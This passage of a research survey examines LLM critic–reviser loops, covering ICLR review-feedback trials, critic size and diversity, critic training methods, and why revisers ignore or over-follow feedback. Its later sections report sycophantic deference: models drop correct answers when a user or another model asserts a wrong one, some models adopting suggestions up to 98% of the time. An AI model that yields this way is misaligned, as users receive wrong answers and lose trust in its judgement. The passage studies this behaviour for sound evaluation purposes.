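Convenience also affects acceptance. The strongest predictor of developers resolving a comment was whether it included replacement code they could apply directly. Such a comment is easier to accept whether or not it is right, and the drawbacks may appear later. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did.

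### A randomised trial with peer reviewers

None of these field studies can show what developers would have done without the comments. A trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, could show what peer reviewers would have done without feedback on their written reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 peer reviews for feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system checked the reviews for vague comments, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

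Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The first figure excludes about 3,500 reviews that were selected for feedback but didn't receive any, mostly because they didn't need it. Even if none of those were updated, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback raised the rate by at least 13 points.

Reviewers used only 17.7% of the suggestions, according to a model's count. Two researchers compared 100 original reviews with their updated versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews from reviewers who had used more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result provides little evidence about the suggestions that reviewers ignored.

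One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The system replied that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to one about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The trial counts this as an adopted suggestion. The new question is more specific, but the trial did not measure whether it is a better criticism of the paper.

To avoid false alarms, the system could tell reviewers they had misunderstood the paper only if it was certain and quoted the passage that proved it. As a result, it rarely pointed out misunderstandings, and most of its feedback asked reviewers to be more specific. Such requests are seldom wrong, but they leave most of the reviewers' factual errors unidentified.

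## Whether the critic must be stronger, different or better informed

An outside critic can beat self-criticism because it is more capable than the generator, because it makes different mistakes, or because it has information the generator lacks. Many studies change all of these at once. For example, the outside critic that Xu and colleagues used for translations was a different model with special training, and it also had access to the reference translation.

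Developers need to know whether the critic must be stronger, different or better informed, because each option costs a different amount. A stronger model costs more per critique. A different model of similar strength may cost no more than the generator, and giving the critic more information may cost almost nothing if the tests or records already exist.

### Separating the three advantages

In the order for 24 pens, the draft added the discount instead of subtracting it. A stronger critic might catch the error because it is better at calculating discounts. A different critic of equal strength might catch it because it tends to make mistakes elsewhere, such as in the delivery charge. A better-informed critic might catch it because it has the shop's invoice for 62.60 euros.

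| Advantage | What an experiment should change | What it should keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Greater ability | The critic's size, within one family of models | The critic's information, the generator and the reviser |
| Different errors | Whose drafts each critic reads | The set of critics and their information |
| More information | Whether the critic sees test results, a reference answer or other facts | The critic, the generator and the reviser |

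Difference is the hardest to isolate, because two models are rarely equally able. One solution is to have models A and B each criticise both their own drafts and the other's. If r(A, B) is the share of errors in B's drafts that A finds, then

advantage of difference = ½[r(A, B) + r(B, A)] − ½[r(A, A) + r(B, B)]

Suppose A finds 50% of its own errors and 60% of B's, while B finds 35% of its own and 45% of A's. On average, the models find 52.5% of each other's errors and 42.5% of their own, so using a different model as the critic gives an advantage of 10 points. A is the better critic of both models' drafts, but this raises both averages equally and cancels out. So does any difference in how hard the two models' errors are to find. A researcher who tested only A's drafts would see A catch 50% of the errors and B catch 45%, and might wrongly conclude that using a different model doesn't help.

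### How much the critic's ability matters

Yang and colleagues varied the size of the generator, the critic and the reviser one at a time, keeping the other two at the largest size. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion. The table gives the Qwen3 results. Its middle columns show the gap between the best and worst scores as each model changed size. The gaps are in percentage points, except for the story task, which GPT-4 rated.

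| Task | Generator | Critic | Reviser | Gain from the smallest critic over none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 to 10.3 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 to 5.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 7.9 to 8.0 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 to 11.1 |
| Adding a sentence to a story | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 to 4.0 |

The critic's size mattered least in all five tasks, and the same was true for Gemma 3. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter critic beat having no critic. In four of the five tasks, adding that critic improved results more than going from the worst critic size to the best. The reviser made a second pass with or without a critique, so the extra attempt can't explain the gain.

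Yang and colleagues also scored samples of critiques by hand. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest model's critiques and 70% of the largest model's contained nothing misleading. The larger critic's main advantage was finding more errors. In the meeting plan described in the first section, the small critic identified that Ronald's meeting was too short but missed the problem with Nancy's.

A weak reviser did far more harm than a weak critic. When Yang and colleagues varied the reviser's size, the revisions scored lower than the first drafts in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and size. They examined 50 drafts that the smallest reviser had made worse. In 41 of them, the critique had not been misleading, but the reviser had damaged parts of the draft that were already right.

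However, the experiment did not test a critic stronger than the generator, which is the case that matters most to the argument for a stronger critic. The generator stayed at the largest size while the critic varied, so every critic was either weaker or the same model. The results show that a developer can often use a smaller critic with little loss in performance, but not that a stronger one would bring no benefit. The tasks were also fairly easy to check. The meeting plans involved at most five people, and a very small model can check that 60 minutes is less than 75.

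MINT, the benchmark in which GPT-4 comments on other models' work, does include stronger critics. Wang and colleagues had seven models comment on GPT-3.5's work. The table shows, in percentage points, the difference between each commentator's own success rate on the problems and GPT-3.5's, and the change in GPT-3.5's success rate when it received the comments.

| Commentator | Own success rate against GPT-3.5's | Effect of its comments |
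|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +33.3 | +15.2 |
| Claude Instant | +9.7 | +1.5 |
| GPT-3.5-16k | +4.1 | −10.4 |
| CodeLlama-34B | −8.0 | +2.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | −9.7 | −0.5 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | −18.3 | −14.0 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | −19.1 | +3.2 |

GPT-4 was by far the strongest model and the best commentator. Among the other six models, skill at solving the problems was almost unrelated to skill at helping GPT-3.5 solve them (correlation 0.07). GPT-3.5-16k, a version of GPT-3.5 that accepts longer texts, was slightly better at the problems than GPT-3.5, but its advice seriously harmed GPT-3.5's results.

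CodeLlama-34B-Instruct's success is less surprising than it looks. Its own success rate was low partly because it put the wrong markers around its code in every programming task, so the score understates its ability. Its gain of 3.2 points on 586 problems could also be partly due to chance.

The choice of critic mattered much more in MINT than in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. One likely reason is that the revisers differed. The critique was misleading for 9 of the 50 damaged drafts, and the smallest reviser followed it while the largest ignored it. GPT-3.5 may have been more like the smallest reviser, and easily misled. The critics in MINT also commented after every turn, so one bad comment could spoil later steps, whereas Yang and colleagues allowed only one revision. And many of MINT's problems require more knowledge to check than a timetable does.

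A small experiment on competition programming suggests that a critic's ability can matter even when it has good information. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave critics of three sizes the results of running each program. With a 32-billion-parameter generator, a 7-billion-parameter critic brought no improvement, a 14-billion one raised the number of solved problems by 30%, and a 32-billion one raised it by 50%. But with a 7-billion generator, the largest critic lowered the number by 11%. The percentages are all multiples of a ninth, a tenth or an eleventh, which suggests that each generator initially solved only about ten problems. Most of these differences may therefore amount to a few programs.

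### Whether a different model finds different errors

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, came closest to the crossed design described above. Their models judged answers written by themselves, by other models in the same family, and by models from other families. They measured the benefit as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

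If 60% of a model's answers are right, but 75% of those the judge accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. A system's accuracy would rise by roughly this much if it kept generating answers until the judge accepted one.

Models improved most when a model from another family judged their answers and least when they judged their own. The gain shrank as the judge's own answers became more similar to those of the model it judged. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came from themselves or a closely related model.

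This supports the idea that a different critic helps, but some of the pattern could arise even if it didn't. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, so filtering them can't add much, and the few wrong ones are probably hard for anyone to spot. Lu and colleagues average the results for each group, which doesn't fully remove this effect. They also suggest that some models already check their work while answering. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1 to 2% for older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The judges only accepted or rejected answers, so the study doesn't show whether a different model writes a more useful critique.

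In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested written reviews of 30 pieces by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors in total. Song had already used these pieces to study reviews in a fresh session. The new reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Including Claude's earlier reviews, the study covered ten conditions and 900 sessions.

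A single review by a different model was not clearly better than one by Claude in a fresh session. On F1, the combined score from that study, GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, Claude 28.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 24.0%. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude was not statistically significant.

Two reviews by different models did better than two by Claude:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
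| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

But GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. On the 145 errors for which Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment shows a benefit from adding GPT-5.4 to Claude, but it can't show whether that benefit comes from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer or from its being a different model. Having GPT-5.4 write some of the drafts would make it possible to tell.

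The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 errors in its review and GPT-5.4 found 64, for a combined total of 85. If their finds had been independent, the total would have been about 96. The size of the pair's lead over two Claude reviews is also uncertain, because Song highlights one of the better mixed pairs of reviews. The language mismatch in the earlier study affects this comparison too, and may have hidden some of Claude's finds.

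A different model can also introduce errors of its own. Song attributed 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to the reviewer's own training. Most of these were claims that some feature or tool in the draft did not exist. A critic whose training data lacks a new tool may lead the reviser to remove a correct reference to it.

### Shared errors between models

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, according to Song's summary. If each question had four options and models chose at random among the three wrong ones, they would agree only 33% of the time.

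More accurate models had more errors in common, and so did related models. But models from different companies can also make the same errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how this can affect a group of models. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

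Correlated errors limit what a different critic can catch, but it can still be useful because it doesn't have to win a majority vote. Suppose the critic would fail half of the questions that the generator got wrong, and would give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It then shares the generator's mistake on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the wrong drafts and will probably approve them. On another 20%, it would give a different wrong answer, so it may rightly object but suggest a bad correction. On the remaining 50%, it would answer correctly and could help fix the draft.

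### What information adds

Information is easier to isolate, because a researcher can give it to the same critic in one condition and withhold it in another. Xie and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, which wrote, criticised and revised its own programs for a set of competition problems called CodeContests. All figures are percentages of all the problems in the set.

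| What the reviser received | Right after revision | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first draft) | 7.9 | – | – |
| The model's own critique | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Raw test results | 9.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| The model's own critique, written with the test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

Giving the critic test results raised the improvement from 0.5 points to 3.9, even though the critic was neither stronger than the generator nor different from it. Slightly more than half of the extra gain came from breaking fewer working programs, and the rest came from fixing more faulty ones. The raw test results alone helped much less than a critique based on them.

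The experiment by Han and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since GPT-4o improved greatly on its own comments once it could see the reference code. Developers rarely have such code, but many have tests.

Information can also mislead a critic, as the reference solutions did in MINT's household tasks.

### Training a critic on the corrections it causes

A critic can also become better at criticism without becoming a stronger model in general. Xie and colleagues call their training method CTRL. It starts with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, one as the generator, which never changes, and one as the critic. The training has four steps:

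1. The generator writes a program for a competition problem, and a computer runs it on the problem's tests.
2. The critic writes a critique with a hint based on the results, such as the exact test that failed. Xie and colleagues then train it to write such critiques without the hint.
3. The critic writes several critiques of the same draft, now without seeing any test results. The generator revises the draft once for each critique. A critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
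4. Training makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

The strength of the push in the last step depends on

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four critiques leads to a working program, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three each get −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, that draft provides no training signal for the critic. The reward depends only on whether the revised program works, so nobody has to judge whether a critique is well written or even accurate. This also discourages false alarms, since a critique that causes the generator to break a working program gets no reward.

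The table shows the percentage of problems solved after one revision on three programming benchmarks.

| Generator | Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 7.9 | 30.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Itself, untrained | 8.4 | 32.1 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-4o | 10.7 | 32.3 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Trained critic | 11.8 | 33.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | None | 20.6 | 32.3 | 77.7 |
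| GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 20.2 | 35.4 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | Itself | 21.0 | 34.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | Trained critic | 23.0 | 33.4 | 77.8 |

The trained critic helped its own generator more than GPT-4o did on all three benchmarks. On CodeContests, it did as well without test results as the untrained model had done with them, so training had given it some of the information the tests provide. Five rounds of revision raised the CodeContests score to 16.2%.

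After the second step alone, the critic brought the score only to 8.4%, because its critiques led the generator to spoil 3.0% of the programs. The reward-based training cut that share to 0.8% and raised the share of programs repaired from 3.5% to 4.7%. Almost two thirds of the improvement from that stage therefore came from spoiling fewer programs.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the critic can also guide a stronger model, GPT-4o. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from CodeContests, where GPT-4o started far ahead of Qwen2.5-Coder and rose from 20.6% to 23.0%, or to 25.5% after five rounds. On the other two benchmarks, GPT-4o was hardly stronger than Qwen2.5-Coder, if at all. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o improved more with the untrained critic than with the trained one.

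CTRL needs tests, so it can't train a critic of summaries or conversations. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tests with a judge model. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, and the generator produces five revisions from each. The judge compares every revision with the original draft twice, in both orders, and gives 1 for a better revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a worse one. The average of a critique's ten scores is its "critique utility". Seven wins, two ties and a loss would give 0.8. Training then makes the critic more likely to write critiques with higher utility.

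Yu and colleagues trained five small models on dialogue, summaries, questions, maths and programming, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Their training raised the utility of Llama-3-8B's critiques from 75.8 to 84.3 out of 100. Training the same model on critiques that a judge liked, regardless of their effect, lowered it to 72.9. This fits MINT's human comparison, where people clearly preferred GPT-4's comments but the answers that followed differed little.

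Tests with known answers also showed gains, and they measure correctness more directly than GPT-4's preferences do. On a set of school maths problems, the generators' average accuracy after revision was 71.0% with the trained Llama-3-8B as critic, compared with 58.1% when the critic was untrained. With the much larger Llama-3-70B, which had no training as a critic, it was 76.1%. Training therefore closed only part of the gap in ability between the two models.

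The trained small critics also seemed to help a stronger generator. Llama-3-70B's revisions of its own drafts scored 87.5 for utility without a critique, 81.5 with critiques from an untrained Llama-2-7B, and 92.1 with critiques from the trained version. The drop with the untrained critic contradicts Yang and colleagues' finding that even a very small critic is better than none. Yu and colleagues report results for each generator only as GPT-4's judgements, though, and the trained critic may have led Llama-3-70B to write in a way that GPT-4 rates highly.

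### When no stronger critic exists

The strongest available model can't have a stronger critic. It could criticise itself, but *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that weaker models from another family can do better. Claude Sonnet 4 was the agent in τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier, and in UserBench, where an agent has to find out a traveller's preferences and recommend the best options. In τ-bench, the critic checked any action that would change the shop's or airline's records, and in UserBench it checked the final recommendation. Claude could then revise its decision before acting.

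| Critic for Claude Sonnet 4 | τ-bench, tasks completed | UserBench, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.2% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.3% | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as a critic | 65.5% | 41.8 |

The Qwen3 critics with 8 and 32 billion parameters helped more than Claude itself in both parts of τ-bench and all three parts of UserBench, though some of the differences are small. Greater general ability can't explain this. Better information apparently can't either, since the critics all had the same job of checking the agent's decisions against the rules and the conversation. A plausible explanation is that Qwen3 makes different errors from Claude, although it may also just be better at this kind of checking. Larger Qwen3 critics did better on average than smaller ones, so ability still had some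 effect.

Jiang and colleagues trained the last critic in the table on its own successful interventions. They looked for tasks that Claude often failed alone, ran them again with the critic, and kept the runs in which the critic objected at least once and Claude then succeeded. This training brought the 8-billion-parameter model up to the level of the 32-billion one on τ-bench and above it on UserBench.

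Even the strongest model can use a different model as its critic, but the benefit may shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that the most accurate alternatives will share more of the strongest model's errors. Weaker critics may raise more false alarms, which do the most harm when the generator is usually right.

A critic need not be a stronger model overall, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that models were typically better at choosing among candidate answers than at answering. Training can widen this advantage without help from a stronger model. CTRL's critic started as a copy of its generator and was trained with rewards from tests. When Yu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B judge the revisions produced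 with its own critiques, the trained critic scored 82.6, slightly below the 84.3 it reached with a much larger judge.

More information is available no matter how strong the generator is. The strongest model can still run tests, consult records and check sources, and even a small critic can have facts that the generator never saw, such as that the cook is vegan.

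## Whether the reviser acts on the critique

A sound critique helps only if the reviser acts on it, which is the fifth premise. A failed revision is poor evidence of whether it did. Suppose the second draft of the order for 24 pens still comes to 91.40 euros. The critic may have pointed to the wrong line. Or it may have correctly pointed to line 3, and the reviser either left that line alone or tried to correct it and got the discount wrong again. The total is the same in all three cases, although the critique was wrong only in the first.

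Researchers can separate the critic's failures from the reviser's by making sure the feedback is correct. They can use an informed critic or have a program measure the draft and report every fault.

### Ten attempts with an informed critic

*Feedback Friction* used GPT-4.1 mini as the informed critic, with a filter that masked the final answer if a critique revealed it. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, revised their answers for up to ten rounds on nine sets of questions. Only wrong answers went back for revision, so the loop could not make a right answer wrong.

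Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. Every model stopped short of its target, the accuracy it would have reached by making full use of the feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the target on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, and 3% to 8% below on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Detailed criticism did help. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with written critiques, 26.7 points more than when it learned only that its answer was wrong.

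OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the questions that the two Claude models never got right. Depending on the model and the test, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to resistance, meaning that the critique was clear and accurate but the model still failed to use it. Faulty critiques accounted for up to 30.8%, even though the critic had the answer. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of o4-mini's labels. The 100% figure is for AIME and covers very few questions, since the whole set has only 30.

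"Resistance" is a slightly misleading name, because it also covers models that tried to follow the critique and couldn't. When the task was to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, no model scored above 20% even after ten rounds. A model that is told of a mistake in such a long calculation can easily make another.

Inability is a much less likely explanation for the models' errors on the multiple-choice questions. A model could eventually get those right by elimination, but the models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already rejected.

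*Feedback Friction* looked for the cause and found little support for four explanations:

- Confidence. Models that gave their first answer a higher probability were no less likely to correct it.
- Familiarity. Questions about well-known people and things, judged by Wikipedia page views, were not consistently harder to correct.
- Complexity. The number of reasoning steps a problem required had little to do with resistance.
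- Stubborn questions. Different models got stuck on different questions.

These tests are mostly correlational, so they make each explanation less likely but don't rule it out. Accuracy did rise when the models were forced to try new answers, by generating 25 in each round and discarding those already rejected, but it still fell short of the target.

### Feedback from a program

The critiques in that experiment were sometimes wrong. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed this problem by having a program write the feedback. They gave 19 models three kinds of writing task, with 480 cases of each:

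- Exact length: write a text with an exact number of words that includes certain words or phrases.
- Word placement: use given words, in some cases at set positions or at the ends of sentences.
- Sentence rules: write a set number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within a length limit.

After each draft, the program listed every requirement that the draft still broke. If a text had 127 words instead of 120, for example, the feedback gave both numbers and stated that seven words had to be cut. The model could revise up to eight times. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of cases in which the model met every requirement.

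| Model | Exact length | Word placement | Sentence rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

On these tasks, the problem has nearly disappeared for the strongest models, and the feedback clearly accounts for most of the success. GPT-5.6 Sol met the exact-length requirements in only 5.2% of first drafts, but in 99.6% of cases within nine drafts. Nine independent drafts, each with a 5.2% chance, would have succeeded in about 38% of cases. But the model needed several rounds. Its success rate was 32.4% after one revision and 84.3% after three, so a loop with a single revision would have failed about two thirds of the time.

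Jiang and colleagues had different models revise the same drafts in 240 exact-length cases, to test whether a strong model does well only because its first draft is closer to the target. Llama 3.1 8B did far better than three other small models, even with the drafts those models had written.

| Who wrote the first draft | Llama 3.1 8B revises | The draft's author revises |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | 15.8% |
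| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | 8.3% |

When all four models revised Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases and the other three in 12.9% to 33.8%, so the gap comes from how the models revise rather than from the drafts. Model size explains only part of the gap. Larger Qwen3 models did better on average than smaller ones of the same type, much as Yang and colleagues found for revisers, but Llama 3.1 8B beat a Qwen3 model four times its size.

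Some models barely responded to numerical feedback. When the program asked one Qwen3 model for anything from ten fewer words to twenty more, the typical change in length was zero. In 79% to 90% of failed cases, depending on the kind of task, a model repeated an earlier draft exactly. More than half of the exact-length failures ended with three identical drafts in a row.

Clearing the conversation didn't help these cases much. Jiang and colleagues took exact-length cases in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had begun repeating itself and removed everything except the task, the current draft and the latest report. This raised the share of next drafts that were new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM-4, but final success rose only from 10.9% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM-4. More rounds didn't help much either, as only 12 of 144 failed cases that continued for up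 to 32 revisions succeeded.

### Criticism of open-ended work

A reviser usually has to interpret criticism of an essay or a piece of advice, but not a word count. Most of the leading models did well with guidance in the checklist experiment by Lee and colleagues, but more recent evidence is less encouraging.

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at each task, with feedback after each failure. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared 842 revisions with the feedback that prompted them. The revisions came from two programming benchmarks, a test of following complex instructions, and a test of specialist reasoning called DKR. Claude judged that 44% of the revisions addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 22% addressed none.

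Revisions that dealt with all of the feedback often still failed. In the instruction and DKR tests, where a response has to meet many requirements at once, many of these revisions failed because they broke something that had been right before. In programming, some models sometimes resubmitted the same program. Qwen3 Coder Flash did this in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

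In one task, the model played an adviser on side jobs that had to decline questions on other subjects. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered and received feedback that it should have declined. It kept its answer in every revision and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback and added the refusal on its third attempt.

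Because revisers differ in this way, a critique that helps one may not help another. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore judges a critique by whether a particular reviser acts on it and improves the intended aspect.

In open-ended work, it's also less clear that a reviser should always comply. Another task was to act as a strength coach for women. A user who played on a men's netball team asked for a training plan, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused, as it was supposed to. The grading criteria required the model to give the user's gender as the reason, but it kept mentioning the team instead and failed all five attempts. That counts as ignoring feedback, though many readers would find the refusal clear enough.

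Yen and colleagues also varied the information available to the critic. The table shows how many of the requirements missed by the first DKR attempt were met in the best later attempt, across five models.

| What the model received before trying again | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 36.5% |
| A verdict that it had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
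| A critique by a model with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Revising with a critic that didn't know the criteria worked no better than making a fresh attempt. The revisers did much better when the critic knew the criteria, so poor criticism accounted for much of the trouble on this test. But they still left about a quarter of the missed requirements unmet.

These results don't settle whether the strongest models have overcome the problem in open-ended work. They come from models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, not from the two that were nearly perfect with feedback from a program. A model also wrote the DKR critiques, so some requirements may have gone unmet because the critiques were flawed.

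### Giving way to a wrong critique

A reviser that does whatever the critic asks will also follow bad advice. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) measured how often eight models did this on multiple-choice questions. For each model, they collected questions on which another model had given a different answer. About half of the model's answers were right, and whenever its answer was wrong, the other model's was right.

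They then presented the rival answer in several ways. In one version, the model saw both answers side by side and chose the better one. In the others, the rival answer came as a user's reply to the model's own answer. The table shows how often, on average, the models adopted the rival answer.

| How the rival answer was presented | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference, in points |
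|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| User's reply with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| User's reply, answer only, formal wording | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

Seven of the eight models accepted an argument more often when it came as a user's reply than when it appeared in a side-by-side comparison. The bluntest reply was the most persuasive, although it gave no reasons. It led the models to correct nearly all their wrong answers, but also to abandon three quarters of their right ones. If a good generator were paired with a critic that often raised false alarms, a reviser that yielded this easily would replace many right answers with wrong ones.

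Kim and Khashabi attribute the blunt reply's strong effect to its casual, assertive style. But a model could also interpret "The answer should be C" as an instruction to write C, while the formal replies included an instruction to take its earlier analysis into account. The experiment therefore changed the instructions as well as the tone.

Newer models still adopt suggested answers, though some do so much less often. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two Claude models and two versions of GPT-5.6. They suggested a different answer to each question, and the suggestion was right in half of the cases. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% of the time when it came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%.

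The model that resisted users' mistakes also rejected many sound corrections. Instructions not to defer to the user similarly made models less responsive to reliable sources. When Shapira and colleagues switched off 1,000 internal weights that supported deference to users in two small open models, the models also accepted fewer correct suggestions from other sources. A developer who trains a reviser to defer less may therefore lose some of the benefit of good criticism.

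Yet Claude Opus 5 also succeeded in 99% of the tasks with feedback from a program. A likely reason for the contrast is that a model can check a complaint about a missing word against its draft, while a bare statement that the answer is C gives it nothing to check. If so, a cautious reviser is more likely to act on a critique that gives evidence of the error than on one that only asserts it.

A model that can check a suggestion may still not act on the result. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, used the same problems to test separately whether models could judge a proposed solution and whether they would adopt it. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a solution when asked to judge it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence while they solved the problem.

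Models also defer to other models. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model could answer correctly from the evidence it had, then added a message from another model. This made 11.1% of the right answers wrong, and up to 32% for one combination of model and test. In 77 of the 82 cases they examined closely, the model had copied the other model's wrong answer. A critique that only locates an error is safer in this respect because it offers no answer to copy. When Gong and colleagues supplied an error's location instead, the true location helped most and a false one didn't help.

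### A critique in the user's name

A developer who replaces the user with a critic model has to decide how to present the critique to the reviser. The easiest way is to put it in the user's turn, as though the user had written it. This may well make the reviser more likely to follow both good and bad criticism. That is an inference, because none of these studies tested whether a reviser responds differently to the same full critiques of a draft when they are attributed to the user rather than to another model.

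The closest evidence comes from Shapira and colleagues, who found that models followed an unsupported false claim more often when the user made it than when the user attributed it to someone else. This doesn't seem to be an attempt to please the user, since the models followed the claim about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer.

A reviser also has good reason to treat the user's words differently from a critic's. Users have the final say on what they want, though not on matters of fact such as the product of 24 and 3. Presenting a critique as the user's gives the same authority to any requirement the critic has invented.

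Other labels have had mixed effects. In Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, four models read that nine others had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The models followed a wrong answer on reading questions 36.5% of the time when the nine were labelled as experts and 16.0% when they were labelled as language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models. Gong and colleagues found no significant difference whether they described the same message as a teammate's work, described it as unverified tool output, or gave no description.

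A source label may matter less when the message gives reasons, as most critiques do. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), an anonymous source and an expert gave the same two-sentence explanation. For four newer models, the expert label raised the effect by only 1.2 to 2.4 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Labeling a critique as the user's might therefore add little if it is well argued and more if it is a bare complaint.

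A developer can limit the damage by labelling the critique as another model's and telling the reviser to check each point first. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) offers some support for this. As in Tsui's experiment, models let a wrong claim pass in their own reasoning, but they rejected it in a message from the user or a tool when asked to check it. Given what Kawada and Kellis found, however, the check may have to be a separate step that decides whether the reviser sees the point. Another option is to have a model compare the old and new drafts side by side before accepting the revision. Side-by-side comparison gave the best balance of corrections to losses in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, although the models still gave up almost a third of their right answers.
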